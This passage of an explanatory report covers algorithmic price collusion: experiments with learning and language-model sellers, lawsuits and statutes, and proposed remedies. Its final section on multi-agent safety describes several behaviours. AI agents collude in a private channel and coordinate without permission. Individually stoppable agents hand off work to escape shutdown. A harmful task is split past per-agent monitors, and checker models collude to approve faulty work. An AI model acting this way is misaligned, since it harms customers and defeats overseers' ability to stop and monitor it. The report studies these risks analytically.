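These participants could not talk to each other, but the button gave both of them the same high starting price and the same response to undercutting. Separately trained Q-learners mostly failed to coordinate in this way when they met a new partner, but a vendor can solve that problem with a default setting. Hillenbrand and colleagues explain that a vendor may also have a reason to do so, because a platform earns more commission at higher prices and a software company keeps clients who make good profits.

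The chatbot's small effect may partly reflect how people used it. Between 65% and 74% of participants with access to one sent it at least one message, and nobody had to follow its advice. When Hillenbrand and colleagues had language models design the strategies themselves, reasoning models often produced tit-for-tat strategies and reached higher prices than people did. Models without reasoning produced undercutting strategies more often and reached low prices.

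The participants were not professional sellers, and a market with two sellers and nine prices is much simpler than Amazon. But the market was the same for everyone, so the differences in price must have come from the design of the dashboard, a cause that researchers can only guess at in field studies.

### Which algorithms firms use

Simulations of learning sellers are more relevant to real prices if many firms use software that learns, but surveys rarely measure how many do. The SBE Council (2026), an advocacy group for small businesses, found that six in ten small firms in the United States use or plan to use pricing tools, but these tools range from fixed rules to artificial intelligence. Hillenbrand and colleagues cite research from 2023 that found rule-based tools still far more common in online retail than reinforcement learning or other complex methods.

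Some large firms use reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) mentions several that say so publicly, including the Chinese company Alibaba, which has used deep reinforcement learning to set prices on a large scale. These announcements show that the method works outside the laboratory, but not how common it is or whether Alibaba's rivals use it.

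In *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, a bulletin of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Adams, Liu and Miller (2026) counted advertisements across the United States for pricing jobs that ask for skills such as machine learning. These jobs' share of all pricing jobs grew more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024, and larger firms were much more likely to advertise them. Firms that hired more of these specialists went on to have somewhat higher mark-ups, which Adams and colleagues suggest may come from charging different customers different prices. The count does not separate jobs involving programs that forecast demand from jobs involving programs that learn prices by trial and error.

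Language-model agents are newer still. McKinsey's *The AI advantage in B2B pricing* reports a November 2025 survey of 419 respondents, in which generally fewer than 10% used AI agents for any given pricing task. Respondents expected that share to grow to between 20% and 45%.

None of these figures separates reinforcement learning from other methods, so the share of firms that price with it is unknown, though it is probably small in online retail. A price rise there is more likely to come from a rule that a person wrote, or from a tool that many sellers share, than from programs that learned to collude by themselves. Petrol may be different, because vendors advertise software that keeps learning from its own results. But they disclose little about how it works, so even a clear rise in margins cannot show what the software has learned.

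## What competition law and proposed remedies can reach

A driver or renter loses the same amount from a high price whether the pricing software punishes undercutting or has merely learned badly. This difference usually does not matter in court either, because the main rules of American and European competition law let firms charge high prices unless they agreed on them or coordinated in some comparable way. Judges therefore look at how the sellers arrived at their prices rather than how their software would respond to a price cut.

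### The agreement requirement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts read all three words as requiring some form of agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about casino hotels, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit describes such an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

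Plaintiffs rarely have a record of the agreement, so they may rely on circumstantial evidence. Evidence that prices rose together is not enough, because each firm may be responding to the market on its own. Plaintiffs also need "plus factors", such as a motive to fix prices, conduct against a firm's own interest, or signs that the firms exchanged assurances. The first two are weak evidence in a market with few sellers. The Third Circuit acknowledges that a firm in such a market may hesitate to cut its price simply because it expects its rivals to follow, so prices can stay above competitive levels without any unlawful act. Economists would call this tacit collusion, and it is legal.

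The legal scholar Donald Turner gave a practical reason for this in 1962. A court can order managers to stop meeting their competitors, but it cannot sensibly order them to set prices as if they did not know how those competitors would react.

European law is somewhat broader, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers concerted practices as well as agreements. In 1972 the EU's Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching a full agreement. In 1975 it added that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do, but may not have direct or indirect contact with them that influences their conduct or reveals its own plans.

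Very little contact can be enough to establish collusion. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. The Court of Justice held that a national court could presume that an agency had taken part in the collusion if it knew of the message and did not distance itself from it.

Two programs that learn separately have no such contact. Each adapts to its rival's public prices and can learn to punish undercutting without its firm knowing. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee under the firm's control, so a firm cannot escape liability by blaming its software. This makes the firm answerable for what the program does, but it doesn't turn a reaction to a public price into a concerted practice. Harrington likewise concludes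 that programs that learn to collude without communicating do not violate American law as courts now interpret it.

Courts could also make the opposite mistake and treat a learning error as evidence of an agreement. The Third Circuit defines conduct against a firm's interest as conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market. A program that stopped exploring too early fits this definition well, because it keeps charging a high price when a lower one would earn more.

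Other provisions do not fill the gap. European law forbids jointly dominant firms to charge unfair prices, but authorities seldom bring such cases. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair methods of competition even without an agreement. But when it tried this against makers of a petrol additive, an appeals court overturned its order in 1984 because the firms had acted independently and for legitimate business reasons.

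### People who agree and let software do the work

Existing law most easily reaches cases in which people agree on prices and then program software to charge them. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, agreed to plead guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers. He and the other sellers had used pricing algorithms to coordinate price changes. A year later the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined Trod, another poster seller, £163,371. Trod and its competitor GB eye had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site and had set up repricing software to keep to the agreement.

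The software meant that nobody had to watch prices all day. But the sellers had made their agreement before they used it, so the authorities did not have to examine what any program had learned.

It is less clear what courts would do if the programs made the agreement themselves, as Anthropic's language-model agents did when they settled on minimum prices in a private channel. The Commission's comparison with an employee suggests the firms would be liable in Europe, because a firm is normally responsible for a price-fixing deal that its sales manager makes without permission. An American court would have to decide whether messages between two programs can count as a meeting of minds between firms whose managers never read them.

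### A vendor shared by competitors

The leading disputes concern competitors that use the same vendor. Lawyers call this arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy when the clients (the spokes) of the vendor (the hub) have an agreement among themselves (the rim). Without a rim, there are only separate contracts between the vendor and each client.

In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, hotel guests sued Cendyn, which owns a pricing program called Rainmaker, and several casino hotels in Atlantic City. According to the complaint, each hotel continuously gave the program its private price and occupancy data, and the program combined the hotels' data to recommend room rates to all of them. The hotels allegedly accepted 90% of the recommendations. They needed a special override to charge a different rate, and Cendyn scored them on how often they used it. A Cendyn executive had also publicly encouraged hotels to avoid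 a "race to the bottom".

The trial court dismissed the case because it saw no rim, meaning no agreement among the hotels themselves. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived it. The judges gave weight to the fact that casino hotels also earn money when their guests gamble, which gives them an unusually strong reason to cut room rates when occupancy falls. Between 2017 and 2019, the defendants' occupancy allegedly fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by 22%. The judges thought the hotels could keep rates high only if each knew that the others would not undercut it, and wrote that they could "think of no other explanation".

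The extra revenue and lower occupancy could have other explanations. Rainmaker may have found that the hotels had been charging too little, or the hotels' demand estimates may have omitted their rivals' prices, an omission that can raise prices without any agreement. One of the defendants, the Hard Rock, also opened in 2018. If the combined figures include it, its new rooms may account for some of the extra revenue and lower occupancy. The court decided only that the guests' account was plausible enough for the case to continue, and it noted that they would face a higher burden later.

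*Gibson v. Cendyn* concerned the same software in Las Vegas but ended differently. In August 2025 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the dismissal of the case. According to *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (Arcieri, 2026), the judges found no illegal agreement because the hotels had independently chosen to use the same program and were free to reject its recommendations. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026, leaving the dismissal in place.

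The two rulings can be reconciled. The Las Vegas guests had not sufficiently alleged that the program used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and Mondaq's *Room Rate Roulette* cites a footnote in which the Ninth Circuit wrote that such an allegation might change its analysis. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging distinction between claims that competitors pooled sensitive private data through the vendor, which can survive an early motion to dismiss, and claims without that allegation, which fail.

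A legal test based on whether pricing software uses competitors' private data is practical, since a court can find out whose data a program uses. But the test does not separate harmful from harmless software very well. Pooled data may only help each firm notice sooner that demand has changed. Conversely, two sellers that follow the same model can end up with matching high prices even if the model never uses private data from either of them.

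RealPage, which sells rental software, has faced several cases of this kind. A federal court in Tennessee let part of the renters' class action proceed because their complaint, unlike the one in *Gibson*, clearly alleged a "melting pot" of confidential data, according to Mondaq's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*. In October 2026 the court gave final approval to settlements of about $360 million with dozens of landlords (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*).

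The US Justice Department brought its own case against RealPage in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. Under the settlement, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, but RealPage can still train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved the settlement by May 2026. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* adds that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing.

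RealPage argues that the federal settlement leaves the states that sued it with nothing to litigate, and a group of states has asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Drivers make similar claims about petrol stations, accusing Marathon, BP and other retailers of handing confidential data and pricing decisions to a vendor called Kalibrate, according to Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices*.

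None of these disputes is about programs that separately learned to collude. The settlements do not establish that RealPage's software raised rents unlawfully, and even a ruling that it did would do little to clarify how the law applies to two Q-learners that see only public prices.

### New statutes and official positions

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price, even if the data is public. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and forbids coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint under the state's antitrust law no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

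New York's law on rental software, in force since December 2025, covers fewer markets but depends less on proving a conspiracy. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software with a "coordinating function". Software has this function if it collects information, such as rents or vacancies, from two or more landlords, processes it by computer and recommends rents or other lease terms. New Jersey followed in 2026 with its own law on rent-setting algorithms.

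Both the Californian and the New York definitions require either a shared algorithm or shared landlords' data. Two sellers that each train their own program on public prices share neither. Sellers could also independently install the same UCB program, which can reach high prices because both copies run the same experiments. California's definition may well cover them if the program uses competitor data, but they would not break the law without an agreement or coercion. If each copy learns only from its own seller's profits, the definition would probably not apply.

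In March 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission argued in the Atlantic City case that competitors may not jointly rely on a common algorithm's prices, even if each can depart from them. In its later case against the landlord Willow Bridge, the department argued that it needed no evidence of a backroom deal or direct communication, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*. The proposed settlement also restricts Willow Bridge's own pricing tools, which may not use private data from other companies or from another Willow Bridge property.

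These are broad readings of "agreement", but they still concern firms that knowingly use a tool that connects them. In a 2018 working paper, the CMA considered hub-and-spoke arrangements the most immediate risk from pricing algorithms and was less certain about autonomous collusion. That ranking still seems right, because there is little evidence of autonomous collusion in real markets.

### Prohibiting certain pricing rules

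Harrington proposes to address collusion without communication by making some pricing algorithms illegal in themselves. He argues that the law focuses on communication between people because nobody can observe the strategy in a manager's head. A program's strategy is in its code, and an investigator can feed the program different price histories and record what it charges. Turner's practical objection is also much weaker for algorithms, because a court can order a firm to remove a pricing rule.

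Harrington suggests using simulated markets to decide which rules to prohibit. Researchers would train programs in these markets, where some would learn to collude and others to compete, and look for properties that are common in the colluding programs and rare in the competing ones. They would then prohibit those properties in the simulation and check whether prices fall without too much loss of efficiency.

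The proposal assumes that an identifiable rule keeps prices high, such as the trigger rule in the first section. It would not cover memoryless programs whose value estimates rise and fall together, or a program that never tested a lower price. Punishment is also hard to define. If a law prohibited any rule that makes a one-period price cut unprofitable for a rival, 946 of the 1,024 pairs of Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained would violate it. If the law instead prohibited only pairs in which neither seller could gain from any deviation, only one pair would violate it.

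The first version seems better for enforcement, because firms whose rules deter only simple price cuts can still harm customers for a long time. But it could prohibit ordinary price matching, because a shop that promises never to be undersold matches every cut in full, just as tit-for-tat does. Regulators would need evidence about the market as well as the code, especially about whether prices are above the Nash level.

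A program that passes a test today may learn a prohibited pricing rule next month, so one approval before launch would not be enough. Firms would have to keep dated copies of their programs and the price histories those programs used.

### Auditing prices for regret

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang propose auditing a seller's data instead of its code. The audit checks whether the seller could have earned much more with other prices, given what its rivals charged. It measures this shortfall with a strict version of regret, similar to swap regret.

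In the market with profits of 5, 3, 8 and 1, two sellers that always price high each have a regret of 3 per period, because undercutting would have earned 8 instead of 5. The regret is the same whether they follow the trigger rule or have never tried the low price. The audit therefore detects both enforced and accidental high prices without requiring proof of a threat.

The audit can also detect a seller that keeps prices high by charging random prices while its rival learns. If the learner settles at 0.5, the random seller earns about 0.125 per period but could have earned almost 0.5 by always charging slightly less than the learner. The random seller would fail the audit but the learner would pass, so auditing only one firm could miss the problem.

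The main weakness of such an audit is that the auditor may not know what a unit costs the seller, and a high price can be the best reply for a seller with high costs. In the usual two-seller market, the true cost is 1 and the monopoly price is 1.93. By the demand formula, a seller that claimed a cost of about 1.54 could present 1.93 as its best price against a rival charging the same. Hartline, Chang Wang and Zhang acknowledge this problem in a 2025 sequel and suggest that regulators limit claimed costs to a reasonable range for the industry.

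The data must also show what other prices would have earned. In the original version, a program has to charge every available price occasionally, which is expensive. The 2025 version relaxes this requirement by calculating the highest regret consistent with the seller's data. A seller that has hardly experimented could fail even if its prices are competitive, because its data are too limited to rule out high regret.

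Hartline and colleagues reply that a good pricing algorithm has little regret anyway and can collect enough data to prove it. That is reasonable for a large online retailer, but a small shop with a few sales a week may never have enough data, and punishing it for bad pricing would be hard to justify.

### Learning from prices nobody charged

Regulators could also require counterfactual updating, which made memoryless Q-learning sellers and simulated traders compete. This remedy is suited to cases where poor information causes high prices.

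The requirement is easiest to meet where a platform can supply the missing results, as Google did for bidders in its advertising auctions. An online marketplace could estimate how many units a seller would have sold at a lower price, but the estimate would depend on a model of demand. Elsewhere, a regulator would have to trust each firm's own model, which may leave out the rival.

Information about rivals also helps programs with memory detect undercutting. A regulator could reduce this risk by giving sellers only an estimate of their own lost sales, not a list of who charged what. Even then, counterfactual updating would not break up a punishment scheme, because it leaves out how the rival would respond later.

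### Platforms that reward price cuts

*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest, 2023) examines how a platform can change the market without judging any seller's software. The simplest rule gives more prominence to sellers with lower prices. In a stronger version, a seller that wins the prominent place by cutting its price has an advantage in keeping that place later.

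The undercutter's advantage weakens the punishment for cutting prices. In the example from the first section, sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.6 to sustain the high price. If the platform's rule lets an undercutter keep enough customers to earn 4 instead of 3 in the later periods, the threshold rises to (8 − 5)/(8 − 4) = 0.75. If the undercutter earns 5 in the later periods, it earns as much as it would have at the high price, so sellers cannot sustain that price however patient they are.

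Johnson and colleagues also tested such rules on Q-learners. Rewarding the cheapest seller helped somewhat, but substantial gains could require rules that take past behavior into account and treat sellers unequally. Without them, the programs could take turns in the prominent spot and share the profits. This is consistent with experience on Amazon, where the Buy Box already favours the cheapest offer but repricing tools still led prices back up.

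The remedy can also harm shoppers, because customers who would have preferred another product may not find it if the platform hides all but one seller. Platforms that charge a percentage of each sale may also prefer higher prices, though Johnson and colleagues found that these rules can raise the platform's own profit. No comparable platform controls which petrol station or apartment building a customer sees first.

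### Separating familiar programs

Q-learning programs that are no longer updating mostly fail to keep prices high when paired with new competitors, so regulators might try to prevent the same programs from competing with each other for long. They could require firms to retrain their software regularly, or stop one vendor from supplying all the sellers in a local market.

Ordering sellers to replace their pricing software would have only a brief effect if the new programs kept learning. The programs studied by Calvano and colleagues would regain most of their lost profit in under two months if sellers repriced every minute. A regulator would therefore have to order new software every few weeks, and customers would bear part of the cost if each new program began with random prices. Programs trained offline could start with better prices, but Luo and colleagues showed that firms may deliberately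 choose programs that resume collusion with unfamiliar programs.

Limits on shared vendors are better justified, because they address identical experiments, correlated recommendations and default settings that give every client the same high starting price. They would be less useful for language models. Markets with models from several developers did not reliably have lower prices than markets with models from only one, so a rule based only on the number of developers would be a poor safeguard.

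### The case against new rules

The main argument against intervention is that pricing software often helps customers. Landlords with such software lowered rents faster in downturns, and merchants on Amazon at first cut their prices when they adopted repricing tools. Better forecasts can also make collusion harder. The Third Circuit cites research by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that a firm that can predict high demand is more tempted to undercut its rivals at those times. A ban on all software that reacts to competitors would lose these benefits, and might raise prices where the software had mostly set them competitively.

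But most of the proposals are narrower than this. RealPage can still forecast demand from a landlord's own data and public information. Platform rules let sellers use any software they like. In Harrington's third step, researchers first test a prohibition in simulations. These tests would also show some of the efficiency lost under the prohibition, although a simulation can include only the benefits that its designers thought of.

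Opponents also worry that innocent firms could be held liable. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation that supported the Atlantic City hotels, asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same pricing formulas in Excel. The Third Circuit took the warning seriously but answered that the complaint described much more than common software, because it described private data flowing into one program that in effect set prices for most of the market. The judges borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. Under that test, if a man named Bob may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not do it either.

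This approach works well for shared vendors but doesn't help with separate learners, which have no common intermediary. For separate learners, detection errors are a serious problem. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 markets have colluding programs, and that a test catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the others. It would flag 45 markets with collusion and 95 without. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, it would still flag about 10 markets without collusion. Nobody knows the true rates, and tests based on simulated Q-learners may do much worse on commercial software.

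The harm from an error depends on what authorities do when a firm fails the test. Heavy fines or prison sentences would be hard to defend when a firm did not know what its program had learned. An order to change the program would harm an innocent firm far less. Authorities could also use regret or a reaction to price cuts only to decide which markets to investigate, then check the sellers' costs and run the actual programs before ordering anything.

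No field study has established autonomous collusion in a real market, so opponents can argue that new rules may address a problem that hardly exists. But collusion could go undetected because researchers cannot see what firms and vendors do not disclose. A duty to keep copies of pricing programs and their data would not restrict prices, and it would let an investigator repeat the forced price cut outside the live market. Because these records contain trade secrets, the authority would have to keep them from competitors, who could otherwise use them to predict each other's prices.

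## Where market collusion fits in multi-agent AI safety

Competition law focuses on what firms agreed to do. AI safety researchers have mostly studied whether a single AI system does what its user or developer wants. Multi-agent safety is the study of harms caused by interactions among AI agents. Pricing programs are its standard example of AI systems that cooperate when they should compete.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

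Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures by how far the agents' goals agree and by whether people want the agents to cooperate:

| Failure | Agents' goals | What people want | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | The agents choose actions that don't fit together |
| Conflict | Partly different | Cooperation | The agents end up with a result that some could improve on at no cost to the others |
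| Collusion | Usually partly different | Competition | The agents cooperate at someone else's expense |

To show miscoordination, researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. One of their examples of conflict is a test in which language models shared a resource such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept it from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

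Hammond and colleagues define collusion broadly as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, partly because it is hard to say whether a simple program intends anything. Harrington's definition is stricter and requires a scheme of rewards and punishments. The broader definition leaves open whether two sellers are "cooperating" if neither has ever tried a lower price.

When agents resolve a conflict among themselves, the result can be collusion against others. In the market with profits of 5, 3, 8 and 1, two sellers that both price low earn 3 each when they could earn 5. This is a conflict between the sellers, but it benefits their customers. If both price high, they resolve the conflict at their customers' expense. Remedies for conflict can therefore make collusion worse. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which agents cooperated better when they cared more about future rewards. In this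 market, giving enough weight to future profit also lets sellers sustain the high price.

They also describe seven risk factors behind such failures. These concern selection pressures, emergent agency, network effects, destabilising dynamics, what agents know, whether they can trust each other and how well they withstand attacks. They connect their case study of collusion, the German petrol stations, with selection pressures and emergent agency.

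Profit creates the selection pressure, because training favours prices that earned more and managers keep software that raised their margins. Emergent agency means that a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has. Two pricing programs might together behave like a cartel, although each pursues only its own firm's profit. Hammond and colleagues would attribute a goal to a group only if doing so helps to predict what the group will do. By that standard, "cartel" describes two programs well if they respond to an undercut by making it unprofitable, but not if they have merely stopped exploring. Hammond and colleagues think the German results strongly suggest collusion, but the data do not show which of these two kinds of program the stations use.

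Other risk factors also apply to pricing. Network effects include failures shared by many agents because they rely on the same model or vendor. Destabilising dynamics can produce absurd prices without collusion. In 2011, two simple programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

### What a check of one agent misses

The pricing case matters to AI safety mainly because of an argument about testing:

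1. Each firm tells its agent to earn as much profit as possible, which is an ordinary and lawful instruction.
2. Each agent does this well. If its rival punishes undercutting, a high price earns the most.
3. No agent lies, sends a secret message or breaks an instruction.
4. Customers still pay more than they would if the agents competed.
5. A check that asks only whether each agent serves its own firm and follows its instructions therefore finds nothing wrong.

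Suppose a developer tests an agent that follows the trigger rule from the first section. With no rivals, the agent charges the monopoly price, as any sole seller would. Against a rival that always charges a low price, it does the same from the second period on and looks competitive. The harm appears only when the agent meets a rival that also starts with a high price and keeps it.

Trained Q-learners could also pass such a test, because they mostly failed to keep prices high with unfamiliar partners once learning was turned off. A developer who tested them only against such partners would have concluded that they priced almost competitively.

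The argument doesn't cover every high price, because its second step is sometimes false. A seller that prices high because it stopped exploring serves its firm badly, and a regret audit of that seller alone could reveal this. Checking agents one at a time is least useful when the high price is each seller's best choice. This happens when rivals enforce the high price, or when a no-regret learner faces a rival that often prices high anyway.

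Even if an investigator finds a punishment rule in one agent's code, whether that rule costs customers anything depends on the other sellers.

### Safety properties that groups can lose

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) argues more generally that safety properties often fail to "compose". Even if every agent in a group has a safety property, the group may lack it, and the group may also have a dangerous ability that none of its members has. Anderson was writing on behalf of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems.

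One such property is corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people stop or correct it. Suppose two agents each stop when told to, but first pass their unfinished work to the other. Stopping either agent then doesn't stop the work. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. He also cites Makins and colleagues, who found that monitoring each agent separately fails when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, and Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

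He also points to recent incidents in which AI agents coordinated without permission when they were supposed to work independently, though he cautions that the agents may have been misbehaving before they found each other.

This shows that a group of individually safe agents can be unsafe, but not how often this happens. Groups are also not always more capable than agents working separately. Anthropic let 45 agents with a shared forum search 15 software projects for security flaws. They found 266, while agents that worked separately found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the parts that both searched, the cost per flaw was about the same.

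Governments have started to treat these failures as a separate category. For example, *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, has a section on failures in agent interaction.

### Copies of one model

Because few companies can afford to train an advanced model, many agents are likely to run on a handful of similar models. Hammond and colleagues warn that such agents may share biases and weaknesses and fail at the same time.

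Anthropic calls its agents "low variance" because they often act alike in situations where people would act in many different ways. Agents differ only in their underlying model, the software around it, and the text they have been given. When all three are similar, agents tend to make similar choices, even when they have almost unlimited options.

In one experiment, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their part of the project the same name. In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents had to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. These agents could have talked to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar problems.

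These coincidences are harmless, but similar choices can overload a shared resource. When agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they began sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Similarity between sellers could raise prices without any threat. Hammond and colleagues describe a kind of reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality in 1983, in which an agent that faces a copy of itself may assume that the copy will make the same choice. In the 5, 3, 8, 1 market, such a seller would expect to earn 5 by pricing high and 3 by pricing low, so pricing high looks better even if the two sellers will never meet again.

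But copies can also settle on a low price. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the agents defected at once, and the small language model that Tran and Yu trained against itself settled near the Nash price. Similarity makes the agents' choices match without determining what those choices are. Matching prices are not evidence of enforcement either, since two copies can reach the same price for the same reason and still not react when one undercuts the other.

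Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and won't all be versions of Claude. But rival firms would still give their pricing agents much the same task and often the same public prices. Anderson concludes that an agent should be monitored by a different model from its own, ideally one from another family, because a copy may go wrong in the same situations as the agent.

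### Whether diversity prevents collusion

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could safely use highly capable AI systems without trusting any individual system. Some systems would propose answers or plans, while others would check them for mistakes and deception. The systems might all collude against the people using them, but Drexler thinks designers can readily prevent this.

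His later adaptation of the argument, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, lists six conditions that make collusion easier and recommends building systems with the opposite conditions. Pricing experiments provide some evidence on all six, although researchers did not design them for this purpose:

| Condition that makes collusion easier | Evidence from pricing experiments |
|---|---|
| Few actors | The Q-learners' profit index was 0.85 with two sellers and 0.56 with four |
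| Collusion that survives some defectors | The index stayed above 0.77 with identical products, where a single undercutter takes every customer |
| Similar actors | Q-learners lost most of their extra profit with new partners, but mixing language models did not reliably lower prices |
| Free communication | Prices rose without any messages |
| Repeated decisions and visible actions | Without memory of past prices, the index fell to little more than 0.12 |
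| Shared knowledge of these conditions | GPT-4 sellers reached high prices without knowing that their rival was a program |

The results best support Drexler's advice to handle repeated decisions with fixed models that keep no record of earlier problems. Keeping no record resembles removing the sellers' memory, which almost eliminated high prices in the Calvano market. Keeping the models fixed matters too, because memoryless programs can still drift towards high prices while they are learning. Limiting communication alone seems much less effective.

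The effect of diversity is harder to judge. The Q-learners that failed to keep prices high with new partners had the same design and settings and differed only in their training history, so even a little diversity disrupted their coordination. This looks like strong support for Drexler's view.

However, the programs recovered most of the loss after learning together for a while. They also had no general method of cooperating with a stranger, whereas a more capable agent might. Mixed groups of language models from different developers often kept prices high even though the models had never trained together. These models may have had more in common than one would expect, since Hammond and colleagues note that the data used to train such models overlaps heavily. The collapse after rematching may therefore be better evidence of the limits of Q-learning than of the value of diversity.

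On the other hand, collusion is harder to prevent in a market than in the systems Drexler has in mind. Firms profit from high prices, and Luo and colleagues found that firms may deliberately choose programs that resume collusion with unfamiliar rivals. Someone who builds a system of AI critics wants critics that don't collude and can choose them accordingly.

How much diversity helps depends on whether the critics fail independently. Suppose each of five critics has a 50% chance of reporting a deceptive answer. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them reports it is about 3%. If the critics are copies that always decide alike, that chance is 50%, and adding more copies doesn't help. The decisions of two models from different companies could be anywhere between independent and identical.

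Some critics of Drexler's approach expect far more capable systems to cooperate in ways their designers did not foresee, if all the systems would gain from it. Experiments with Q-learners cannot rule this out. Drexler claims only that careful design can prevent collusion, not that collusion will never arise by default. Hammond and colleagues point out that very few studies have tested whether safety schemes of this kind withstand collusion.

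### Harmful processes that no single agent steers

Drexler relies on choosing and arranging the agents well. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, doubts that attention to individual agents is always enough. He focuses on processes that tend to continue no matter which agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the person catches up. Different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

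In his main story, companies compete by automating their management, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other ever faster and sell goods so cheaply that nobody can prove harm under competition law. Eventually they use up things that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in a third, the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. All three versions end the same way because the pressure to produce more drives the process in each.

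One remedy is to ensure that every agent strongly prefers not to harm people. Another is to weaken the competitive pressure and change how the companies interact. Critch considers both valuable and arguably necessary. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says the structure of a market, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, explains such failures better than the actions of particular firms do.

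Price collusion only partly fits this account. Trained Q-learners usually return to their high prices after a disturbance, much as the walkers rejoin their group. But replacing one of them with an unfamiliar agent usually ends the high prices, at least for a while, so the outcome depends heavily on which agents take part. Sellers who all use the same vendor's default settings come closer to what Critch describes, because a new seller's software would follow the same rule as everyone else's.

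Collusion also differs from Critch's story in that the harm comes from too little competition rather than too much. Reducing competitive pressure might help in his story, but it would be the wrong remedy for high prices.

One could object that the companies' owners also die in the story, so agents that served them well should have foreseen this and stopped. This objection does not apply to the pricing case, because the owners benefit from the high prices and an agent that serves them well has no reason to stop.

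### Whether this is an alignment problem

Hammond and colleagues define alignment as the problem of making an AI system act according to the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. By that definition, a pricing agent that lawfully keeps prices high is aligned, because it does what the firm wants even though it harms people outside the firm.

The objection is correct about the word "alignment", and it is part of their point that alignment is not enough. They also mention a broader sense, in which an aligned system must do something good or beneficial. Two agents that overcharge the public would not meet that standard.

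The choice of definition suggests who would want to correct the behavior. If an agent misunderstands what its firm wants, both the firm and the developer have a reason to fix it. If the firm is happy with the high prices, pressure to change the behavior has to come from customers, regulators or a developer with standards of its own. Developers have some influence. According to Anderson, Claude stopped forming cartels in a business simulation after Anthropic removed certain training.

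High prices that result from a learning error are hard to classify under either definition. The firm earns more than it would in competition but less than it could, so it may be satisfied with an agent that performs its task poorly.

In other settings, collusion harms the principal. Suppose a company uses one AI system to write software and another to check it. If the checker approves faulty work because both systems then get better scores, the company is harmed, as customers are when sellers collude in a market. Hammond and colleagues explain that many proposed safety methods depend on this kind of separation between systems. In adversarial training, for example, one system searches for inputs that make another fail, and collusion between them would defeat the purpose.

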